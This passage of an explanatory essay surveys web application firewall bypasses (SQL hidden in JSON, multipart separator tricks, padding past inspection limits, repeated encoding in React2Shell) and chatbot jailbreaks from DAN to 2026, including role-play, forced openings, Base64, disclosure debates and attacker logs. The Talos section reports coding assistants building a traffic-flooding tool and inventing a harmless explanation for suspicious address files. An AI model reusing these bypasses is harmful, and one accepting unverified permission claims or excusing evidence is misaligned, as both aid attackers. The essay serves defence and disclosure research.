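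All the runs began with the same attack, and the researchers had to generate their own training data because no WAF maker would share any. They also didn't test products that combine a classifier with signatures, though such products were becoming common. The sender of a request to a live WAF can normally see only whether it passed. Appelt and colleagues had already worked around this for signature-based WAFs by estimating how close a blocked attack was to passing.

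Language models can now write the variations. In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 write SQL injections, which they tested against ten WAFs. Their best system got 22.73% of its attacks through overall, but results varied widely by filter. Up to 92.49% passed WAF-Brain, while at most 5.70% passed the signature-based ModSecurity and Coraza. That is a good result for signatures, although a 5% success rate is enough for an attacker with a script. All three models are old by now, so current ones would probably do better.

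Defenders can use language models too. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compared four recent models with ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set at its most lenient level.

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 117 | Harmless requests flagged, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity with CRS | 113 | 15 |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 | 23 |
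| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 111 | 23 |

The models detected about as many attacks as the signatures did, but they flagged more harmless requests. ModSecurity's false positive rate of 20% is far higher than its users normally see at this level, which suggests that the harmless requests were unusually hard to classify. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show how well any of these detectors would work against an attacker who adapts.

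### A database feature that WAFs had missed

WAF-A-MoLE rewrote attacks in ways that WAF makers already knew about. In 2022, researchers at the security company Claroty found a way that most WAF makers had overlooked. Claroty's *{JS-ON: Security-OFF}* describes an SQL injection flaw the researchers had discovered in a system for managing wireless networks. Their attack worked on a copy of the system they ran themselves, but Amazon's WAF blocked it on the manufacturer's cloud service.

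The researchers set up their own website behind the same WAF and sent it hundreds of requests to learn how it recognised attacks. They concluded that WAFs either count suspicious SQL words or try to parse the input as SQL. Both methods fail if the input contains SQL that the WAF doesn't recognise, so they looked for some.

Researchers found a way past WAFs using JSON, a common format for exchanging data. Databases had been adding commands for handling JSON since about 2012, and all the major ones now accept them by default. An SQL injection often includes a condition that is always true, such as "if 1 equals 1", and WAFs check for these. With JSON, an attacker can instead have the database check whether the list "ham, olives" contains "ham". This condition is also always true, but it uses symbols that the WAFs' parsers didn't cover. When the researchers put such a condition at the start of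 their attack, Amazon's WAF let the whole attack through.

The same trick worked on products from Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva, but Check Point's WAF stopped it. All five affected companies added JSON to their SQL inspection after Claroty told them. OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023) introduced a signature for the trick to the Core Rule Set. Claroty also wrote an extension that adds the trick to sqlmap, the free attack tool.

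This parser differential arose because the databases had gained a feature that the filters in front of them didn't support for up to ten years, not because anyone had made a mistake in the usual sense. A WAF maker who wants to avoid this has to follow every new version of every database that customers might use.

### The same attack in different packaging

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani et al., 2025) automated the search for parser differentials. Its program took a simple attack that every WAF in the study blocked in an ordinary request, and changed only the headers, separators and field names around it. The study covered JSON, XML and the multipart forms that websites use for file uploads.

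The sender of a multipart form chooses the text that separates its sections and announces it at the top of the request. An internet standard also allows the sender to announce the separator in numbered pieces, which the recipient joins. Suppose a customer at the pizzeria announces the separator "STAR" and then another in two pieces, "MO" and "ON". The WAF uses "STAR", finds a section containing an order for ham, and ignores the rest. The pizzeria's software joins the pieces into "MOON" and finds a different section, containing an order for pineapple.

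The researchers' program generated requests from a grammar for each format, altered them, and sent 373,670 of them through five WAFs to small test applications. They counted a bypass only if the application then recovered the attack intact. This mattered because most WAFs let through requests they can't parse. If they had counted every request that passed the WAF, more than half of the altered requests could have looked like bypasses, although many were too badly broken for any application to read.

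They then removed every change that a bypass didn't need, and discarded the duplicates. That left 1,207 unique bypasses.

| Format | Unique bypasses | Kinds of change that worked |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 |
| Multipart forms | 351 | 12 |
| XML | 299 | 7 |

The total counts pairs of a WAF and a web framework (ready-made software for building web applications), so it is much larger than the number of distinct bypass techniques. Many of the changes were tiny. In one, the sender added an invisible character to the name of a JSON field. In another, the sender left out the header that identifies the request as JSON, so some WAFs didn't inspect it as JSON, but the application still read it. Every framework in the study was vulnerable to at least one bypass.

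The researchers bypassed four of the five WAFs they tested: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. The study's abstract attributes the 1,207 bypasses to all five, including Amazon's, but the table of results marks Amazon's as not bypassed, and the researchers later cite its success as evidence that careful parsing works. They used default settings from July 2024, and three of the WAFs ran version 3.0 of the Core Rule Set. Google rated the report high priority and paid a reward, and Cloudflare said it was working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses but was already replacing the affected rules.

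Akhavani and colleagues also tested whether real websites would accept requests converted to a different format. They took 100 "forgot password" pages from popular sites and excluded about half, for reasons such as language or a test to keep out bots. More than two thirds of the remaining sites sent the form in the web's ordinary format, and only two used multipart. When the researchers converted the ordinary requests to multipart, over 90% of those sites accepted them. An attacker can therefore often use a format that the site itself never uses. But the percentage is probably based on fewer than 40 sites, and the researchers sent no attacks, so it doesn't show how many of these sites had a WAF that would have failed.

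### A strict normaliser for web forms

Their remedy was a normaliser, much like the one Handley and colleagues proposed for network packets in 2001. It reads a multipart request with a strict parser that follows the official grammar, keeps only the parts that a form needs, and writes a new request from them. If it can't do this because the request is malformed or uses an obsolete feature, it rejects the request.

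The researchers tested it on 63 bypasses, drawn from all 12 kinds that worked for multipart forms. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. It also accepted a collection of valid forms from the test suites of three software projects.

This is promising, but the abstract's claim that the normaliser stops every bypass in the study is too strong, because it handles only multipart forms, which account for 351 of the 1,207 bypasses. The researchers also decided not to run their own search program against the normaliser, reasoning that a request that got past it would still face the WAF, which would block anything except the bypasses they had already found. That assumes they had found every bypass, and Tramèr and colleagues would have asked for an attack designed for the new defence.

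A strict WAF may also break websites whose visitors use old or sloppy software, and Akhavani and colleagues didn't blame WAF makers for worrying about this. But Amazon's result suggests that a commercial WAF can parse these formats carefully without losing its customers.

Mistakes in firewall rules can survive for a long time. One rule in the Core Rule Set is meant to check the character encoding that each section of a multipart form declares. In January 2026, its developers announced that the rule had checked only the last section since they introduced it, according to OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026). An attacker could put a forbidden encoding in an earlier section and a harmless one in the last. The developers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

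### Log4Shell

The researchers did all this testing at their own pace. But when somebody publishes a serious flaw in popular software, WAF makers may have only hours to write a virtual patch, and attackers start looking for ways around it the same day.

Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that a huge number of Java programs use to write their logs. Log4j carried out certain instructions in the text it logged, so an attacker could make it fetch and run a program from another computer. The text could come from almost anywhere, such as the name a browser sends to identify itself. Many companies didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, so they couldn't update it immediately.

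WAF makers quickly published rules that matched the beginning of the instruction. But a Log4j instruction could contain others, including one that converts a letter to lower case, and Log4j carried out the inner ones first. Attackers could use these to spell the telltale word one letter at a time, so the whole word appeared only when Log4j assembled it, after the text had passed the WAF. WAF makers had to keep extending their rules while companies searched their systems for the library.

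### React2Shell and the first two days

Four years later, the makers of React and Next.js had time to prepare for a flaw in their software. React is a popular toolkit for building web pages, originally from Meta, and Next.js is a framework based on it from the hosting company Vercel. In late November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could take over a server running a recent version of either with a single request, without logging in. The server rebuilt objects from data in the request without checking their types properly, so an attacker could reach a built-in JavaScript feature that runs text as code. The flaw became known as React2Shell and received the maximum severity score of 10.

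Davidson reported the React2Shell vulnerability to Meta. Before Meta published it on 3 December, Meta and Vercel warned the big hosting and WAF companies so they could have rules in place when it became public. Davidson writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that this coordination meaningfully helped vulnerable sites.

Some of the best evidence for that comes from a later account of those weeks by Sylvie, Davidson's research partner. The two had prepared a list of companies that pay for reports of security flaws, and they tried their attack on those companies as soon as the news was out. It worked on a few, but then Cloudflare's WAF kept blocking it. Although they understood the flaw better than anyone else, they spent about ten hours looking for another way to write the attack, without success.

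Many WAFs stop reading a request after a certain size. Cloudflare inspected the first 128 kilobytes, while Next.js accepted requests of up to a megabyte. Sylvie then put about half a megabyte of filler in front of the part that the WAF was looking for, and the attack went through. Sylvie wrote up the finding for Davidson to pass on to Cloudflare.

The first working attack by anyone else appeared in public about 30 hours after the announcement. Sylvie thinks it would have taken longer if Amazon had not published its WAF rules. Several people who worked with the attack's author said the rules had given them a big clue. A signature has to describe the attack it blocks, so a published virtual patch can also help people rebuild that attack.

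Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counts 582 million requests that matched its React2Shell rules between 3 and 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Many came from security companies' scanners checking who was vulnerable. Three quarters of the requests were 818 bytes or smaller, so most were not padded as Sylvie's had been. However, the count excludes any padded attacks that got past the rules. Cloudflare also added a second rule to catch attempts to bypass the first.

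### Paying for bypasses

On 5 December, Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique that got past its WAF. AI companies have offered similar bounties for jailbreaks. People were going to probe the WAF anyway, and Vercel wanted them to report what they found. Vercel published the results in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*.

| Vercel's bounty | |
|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 116 |
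| Reports | 156 |
| Reports that Vercel accepted as valid | 38 |
| Techniques that earned the reward | 20 |
| Total paid | just over $1 million |
| WAF updates in the first 48 hours | 20 |

Sylvie counts 23 paid techniques, five of them from Sylvie and Davidson. Vercel's engineers reproduced each bypass, turned it into a permanent test, and released updated rules worldwide. This took two hours at first and later 30 minutes, partly because AI models were good at working out the subtle conditions that a report depended on. Vercel also shared the techniques with other hosting companies.

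One technique used repeated encoding. JSON lets a sender write any letter as a numeric code, and most WAFs decode these codes before looking for attacks. Davidson and Sylvie found a way to make React decode the same text several times. A WAF that decoded a fixed number of times would miss an attack encoded once more than that. Sylvie's list of their paid bypasses includes this technique twice, the second time with two more layers of encoding, so Vercel's first fix apparently didn't decode enough layers. Vercel then changed the WAF to keep decoding until nothing was left to decode.

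Vercel's WAF looked for a colon followed by a particular word, because every known version of the attack needed that combination. Another technique got around this check by keeping the two apart in the request and having React join them on the server. Vercel responded by looking for signs of the attack at an earlier stage.

Another participant, in Hacktron's *React2Shell Vercel WAF bypass*, blames such bypasses on "grammar un-equivalence". This is another name for parser differentials, which older writers on WAFs called impedance mismatch. Sylvie suspected that Vercel had underestimated how many capable people would work on the problem day and night for that much money.

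### Counting what the filter missed

Vercel reported that its WAF blocked over 6 million attempts in the weeks after the announcement, 2.3 million of them in a single day. These counts don't show how well the filter worked, because they don't include the attempts that passed. WAF operators nearly always have this problem, because a WAF can't distinguish a successful attack from any other request that it let through.

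Vercel added a second layer of protection inside the program that runs its customers' applications. React2Shell depends on running text as code, so the new layer blocks this while React is building a page. The block works however the attacker writes the request, because the forbidden step is always the same. Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection in a similar way. During a trial, Vercel saw no legitimate application run text as code this way, so blocking it broke nothing. The team behind Deno, another system for running JavaScript, had released this kind of protection first.

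The second layer also raises an alarm whenever it stops something. It sits behind the WAF, so each alarm means a real attack got past the WAF, and Vercel could count false negatives as they happened. On that basis, Vercel called the WAF "extraordinarily effective" against React2Shell.

This is much better evidence than a count of blocked requests, but it is a company's judgement of its own product. Vercel didn't publish the number of alarms. It reported that the second layer covers 96% of its traffic but didn't say when that layer was switched on, and the first days mattered most. Sylvie tested a site about 30 hours after the announcement without realising that Vercel hosted it. The attack worked once it got past the WAF, although Vercel's staff had said that the platform had further protection. Sylvie also disputes public statements by Vercel's chief executive that the WAF fully protected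 vulnerable sites.

Both accounts could be right about different periods. The WAF had holes at first, since Vercel paid for at least 20 of them. It may still have stopped nearly all real attacks, because most attackers were copying published code and few had Davidson's knowledge of React. Vercel described WAF rules as a way to gain time and told customers to update Next.js.

### Twenty-five minutes of errors

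On 5 December, Cloudflare began fixing the size limit by raising the amount of each request that its WAF inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to match Next.js. Its post-mortem doesn't mention Sylvie's report, which had been sent to Cloudflare shortly before.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were introducing the larger limit gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing new WAF rules couldn't handle it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they switched it off, using a system that sends changes to all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. On older servers, this exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The software skipped the test rules as intended, but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist, and crashed.

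For about 25 minutes, nearly every request to the affected websites produced an error, so almost every harmless request became a false positive. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. A side task in an urgent repair caused the failure, not an attacker or the new limit itself.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also after a security change that spread to its whole network at once. It had promised to release such changes more carefully but hadn't finished the work. It also planned to make its systems fail open in more cases, for example by passing traffic without scoring it if a configuration file is damaged. Some services will probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

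### Flaws that a general rule can't cover

In May 2026, the makers of React and Next.js announced another 12 flaws, and this time Cloudflare had very little notice. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists what the company's WAF could do about each flaw.

| Protection available from the WAF | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Existing rules already covered the flaw | 1 |
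| Cloudflare was still investigating | 2 |
| Customers could write a rule for their own site, but a general rule might break other sites | 5 |
| No general rule was possible without a risk of breaking applications | 4 |

The first row shows a small success for signatures. Cloudflare had written those rules for earlier React flaws, but they matched the underlying pattern broadly enough to catch a new flaw that could also make a server stop responding.

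React2Shell was easier to filter than most of the others because an attack had to contain something that ordinary requests never do. Several of the new flaws let a visitor bypass an application's middleware, the code that often checks whether somebody may see a page. A request that does this can look much like a normal one, and a rule that blocks it on one site may block ordinary visitors on another. The owner of a single site may know which requests the site never needs, as Ristic pointed out about virtual patches in 2012. Cloudflare has to choose rules for millions of sites it doesn't know, and it urged its customers to update their software immediately.

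## Chatbot jailbreaks and the communities that share them, 2022 to 2026

A web application usually carries out any valid request, so the firewall in front of it has to block harmful ones. With ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, OpenAI instead trained the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. Users soon began looking for ways around this training and shared what they found.

### DAN

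The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now". A user pasted in long instructions telling ChatGPT to play DAN, a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. In some versions, the character started with points and lost some whenever it refused a question. The user then asked a forbidden question in plain words.

DAN attacked the model's trained refusals, not a guardrail. It left the question readable, so a filter could still have recognised the subject.

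### Two weaknesses in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes such attacks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

These goals can conflict, a problem Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Suppose the pizzeria's owner removes the filter and trains the language model to refuse orders for pineapple. A customer orders a Hawaiian pizza and tells the model to begin its reply with "What a great choice!" The model writes those words because they are harmless and it has learned to follow instructions. It then continues with text that is likely to come next. In its training text, people rarely refuse after saying those words, so the model accepts the order.

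DAN used the same conflict. The prompt contained many instructions for playing the character and a request that the model start its answers with the character's name.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the exact wording of the reply's opening mattered. When the prompt asked for a cheerful opening, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests. When it asked for "Hello!" instead, GPT-4 answered 6%. Another attack banned the phrases that models normally use to refuse, and it worked on 25% of requests. A version with the rules reversed to encourage apologies never worked.

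The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns a huge range of skills from the text it is first trained on, but its safety training covers a much smaller range of examples. The pizzeria's model may have learned Morse code from the web, while every pineapple order in its safety training was in plain English. If a customer orders in Morse code, the model may decode the order but fail to refuse it. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a common encoding that turns text into random-looking letters and digits.

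They tried about 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety tests.

| Method | Requests answered by GPT-4 | Requests answered by Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play similar to DAN | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination of methods against GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
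| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

AIM never succeeded on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came with the same role-play, so it was partly reacting to the role-play itself rather than to the request. Other methods still worked on Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers hadn't seen while designing their attacks, at least one of the three best methods succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

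Wei and colleagues counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, without grading its accuracy, so their figures probably overstate how much useful help an attacker would have got. They also couldn't examine how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence for the two weaknesses is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer support for mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

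Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem. Requests in Base64 hardly ever worked on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it mostly failed to decode them, while GPT-4 could decode them and answered about a third. They argued that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. This applies to guardrails too, because a filter that can't decode Base64 will pass a request that the target model can decode, much as WAFs passed SQL that used JSON.

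Later tests support the prediction about size. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for every system it tested, and that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted. But within six months, the time an attacker needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies credited the developers' work on safeguards for this, so the weaknesses are at least partly repairable.

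### A year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied the jailbreaks that ordinary users were sharing. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources that included Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and websites that collect prompts. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that users had added, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people independently checked a random sample of 400 prompts and nearly always agreed about which were jailbreaks.

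Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine jailbreaks each. The most productive user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The researchers also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 clusters by similar wording. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger ones each involved about 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspected that effective prompts spread and attracted variations, while the rest soon disappeared.

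The earliest large cluster, made up of the original DAN and its close variants, first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants had spread to other parts of Reddit and to Discord. Later prompts added more tricks, such as telling ChatGPT that it was in a special developer mode. The average jailbreak was about one and a half times as long as an ordinary shared prompt, but the researchers found no clear sign that longer ones worked better.

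### How well the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 large clusters. They combined each jailbreak with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibited and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. The results for GPT-3.5 follow.

| Questions | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
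| All 13 subjects | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| Illegal activity only | 5% | 52% | 100% |

The first row is high even without a jailbreak because the prohibited subjects included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, and the model answered most of those questions anyway. The row for illegal activity better shows what jailbreaks added. Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, where the best ones succeeded at least 91% of the time.

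Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. The test used versions of the models from March 2023, so it doesn't show how long that prompt had kept working. Shen and colleagues tested that separately by trying the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
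|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The June update hardly affected the jailbreaks, but 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time by November. The model still answered the plain questions as often as before. It refused even harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers combined them with the failed jailbreaks. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak itself, roughly as a signature does.

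Like a signature, it could be evaded by altering the prompt. Random spelling mistakes in 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10% to 39%, and the best prompt's from 48% to 78%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the average to 34%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten altered versions to do better than with the original. The researchers also tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, and three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, so OpenAI may not have known about those three.

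Separate guardrails did little to help. Shen and colleagues put three in front of or behind the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the average jailbreak's success rate by 9 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3 and 2. People wrote these jailbreaks to beat the model, so the guardrails seem to have failed even though nobody was targeting them. The moderation service looked for categories such as violence, hate and harassment, so it was unlikely to flag an answer that gave bad financial advice. It did much better against the most effective jailbreak, lowering its success rate by 43 points.

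### Copying, patching and changing a few words

In the usual cycle, somebody discovers a jailbreak and posts it. Other users copy it, including many who don't know why it works. The developer also sees it and patches the model. Somebody then changes a few words and posts the new version.

Attackers need much less skill when they can copy a jailbreak, because finding a good one may take many attempts and some understanding of how models behave. The sqlmap developers similarly lowered the skill needed for SQL injection when they built their winning evasion into a free tool. Automation can also help attackers find jailbreaks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, and its researchers then built a prototype that generates them automatically.

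A patch doesn't necessarily stop a jailbreak for good. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and prolific author of jailbreaks, told VentureBeat that none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, to Pliny's knowledge. When people reported that one had stopped working, Pliny could usually revive it with a few more tries or "a couple of word changes". This is Pliny's own account, but it fits what Shen and colleagues found with spelling mistakes.

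Some prompt authors evidently worried about patches. In one cluster that began on Discord, they asked other users not to repost the prompts publicly because reposting could get them detected. The prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Closing one place where people share jailbreaks seems unlikely to stop them for long. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked best, stopped updating after May 2023. From September 2023, other websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' study. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that by June 2026 people were also offering jailbreaks for recent Claude models on Telegram, though an offer doesn't prove that the jailbreak works.

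### Retraining a filter from one example

Sharing jailbreaks also gives defenders examples to train on, as email users do when they report spam. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer could improve a defence with very few examples. The researchers put a guardrail, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of three language models to check each prompt.

The study covered six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, the defender received one or more successful examples and retrained the guardrail, which then faced new attacks of the same kind and a variant that the examples didn't include. For example, if the known attack hid the request in a simple letter-shifting cipher, the variant used Morse code.

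One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had another language model write more. The model summarised how the known jailbreak worked, then wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things, about 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak. At the pizzeria, the owner might catch one order for a "qjofbqqmf", have a program write hundreds of other banned orders in the same cipher, and train the filter on these together with ordinary orders.

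With one example of each kind of attack, the best method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Across both types of test, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the guardrail was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of imitations.

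Peng and colleagues also had a language model write signatures from the same material. After one example, these cut the success of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they did considerably worse on the variants. Retraining the guard model generalised better and hardly increased the number of ordinary requests the system refused. That increase may be slightly understated, because the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection.

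This is strong evidence that a public jailbreak can help defenders, but the test made some of the defenders' work easy. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards and train on them. A real developer first has to notice a jailbreak among a huge number of conversations, or hear about it. The variants were also fixed in advance. Tramèr and colleagues would have recommended studying the retrained guardrail and designing an attack for it, which nobody did. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it.

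Rapid response also depends on how much damage an attacker can do before the developer blocks the jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces an insult does little harm in that time. Peng and colleagues thought rapid response might not be enough where a single answer could cause serious harm. It should work better against projects that need a long series of answers, because the developer may be able to block the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

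### Claims and bounties in 2026

Public claims about jailbreaks are often hard to check. In June 2026, Pliny claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak, one technique that works for a whole class of forbidden requests, but withheld the details, so others couldn't test it.

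The same month, the AI Security Institute took only hours to find universal jailbreaks that made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported. This makes Pliny's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Developers prefer people to report such techniques privately, and some pay for the reports. OpenAI doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 in July, according to The News International's *Can you break ChatGPT?* (2026). Vercel had paid the same amount for each new way to bypass its WAF, but OpenAI's programme was private.

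In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complained that such programmes leave large gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Anthropic also judged the severity of each jailbreak by criteria that researchers couldn't see.

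A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others after reporting it to one. However, after the US government's intervention led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic opened a more permissive programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

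Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google's reason was that fixing them takes long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagreed because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues had found.

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Grok's maker, using the address it gave for such reports. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. Futurism described a similar case, in which two researchers warned several developers about a universal jailbreak. Some didn't answer, and others said it fell outside their bounty programmes.

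Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested that fear of lawsuits might be one reason, because a written record of a known danger could later help somebody sue the company. They offered no direct evidence that this fear had led any company to ignore a report, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a shortage of staff to read reports. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so both writers would benefit from better reporting channels. Still, their description of the programmes' rules doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

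### What real attackers typed

In August 2026, Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompts written by people using AI to commit cybercrime and to find security flaws. The prompts came from logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on a user's computer. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

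Cisco Talos found that attackers in the logs usually told the model they had permission, and it complied. The logs contained no elaborate encoding or sophisticated tricks. Attackers often claimed to own the computers they wanted to attack. Others described their work as a security competition or part of a company's bug bounty. Some split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions, and one group built a system that replaced suspicious verbs with neutral ones.

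One attacker with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test protection on a home network. After some questions, the model built it. Later prompts suggested that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected, and kept objecting while the attacker insisted that the televisions were virtual machines, but it had already provided the basic tool.

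Another user wanted to send messages to tens of millions of email addresses. The model objected that many recipients had never joined the user's website and that the messages would be deceptive. The user replied that the website had once had about 50 million members. The model accepted this without checking and invented a harmless explanation for files whose names suggested the addresses came from other companies.

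*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* counts phrases such as "for research" as a simple way to exploit competing objectives, because they strengthen the model's reasons to help. But a model can be right to accept such a phrase. Security testers attack computers with their owners' permission, and their requests can look the same as a criminal's. At the pizzeria, a customer might write, "I'm the owner, and I need a pineapple pizza to train the staff." No filter can tell from the text whether that is true. It could ask for proof of identity, but this would inconvenience many honest users.

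The logs don't show how common these methods are among all attackers, because they come only from people careless enough to expose their files, who may also be less likely to use sophisticated techniques. Cisco Talos gave few counts, and a log of successful requests usually can't show whether a separate guardrail failed or the model's own training was the only protection. One attacker abandoned a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, and better safeguards on the first model would not have prevented that switch.

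### Whether to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think researchers shouldn't post a powerful jailbreak openly before developers can fix it. Criminals can copy it immediately without having to understand it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons. Developers may also need a long time to respond. In 2023, publicly shared jailbreaks still worked on the June version of GPT-3.5, several months after many of them had appeared.

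On the other hand, keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't stop other people from finding it. In research by one of the two writers, combining simple, already public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If only the developer knows about a weakness, users and governments can't judge how safe the model is, and the developer has less reason to fix it quickly. Publishing a jailbreak also lets every developer train on it, including those the researcher couldn't contact.

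Researchers have often published only part of what they know. Wei and colleagues informed OpenAI and Anthropic first, then explained how their strongest attacks worked without printing the exact prompts. This helps other researchers and makes copying harder, but a skilled reader may still be able to rebuild the attack, as somebody apparently did with React2Shell after Amazon published its WAF rules. Shen and colleagues released their whole collection, which was already scattered online. They had notified five organisations of their findings, but only the developer of the Vicuna model had acknowledged this by the time they submitted the study.

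The harm from publishing a jailbreak also depends on what attackers can do without it. The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs got help with ordinary cybercrime by claiming to have permission, so a published jailbreak might not have helped them much. One could matter far more for biological weapons. In Davies's account, getting past the safeguards on that subject took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and a published technique could save an attacker most of that time.

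Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, judge them by public criteria and warn all affected developers at once. Researchers could publish after a limited period, whether or not the developer approved. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

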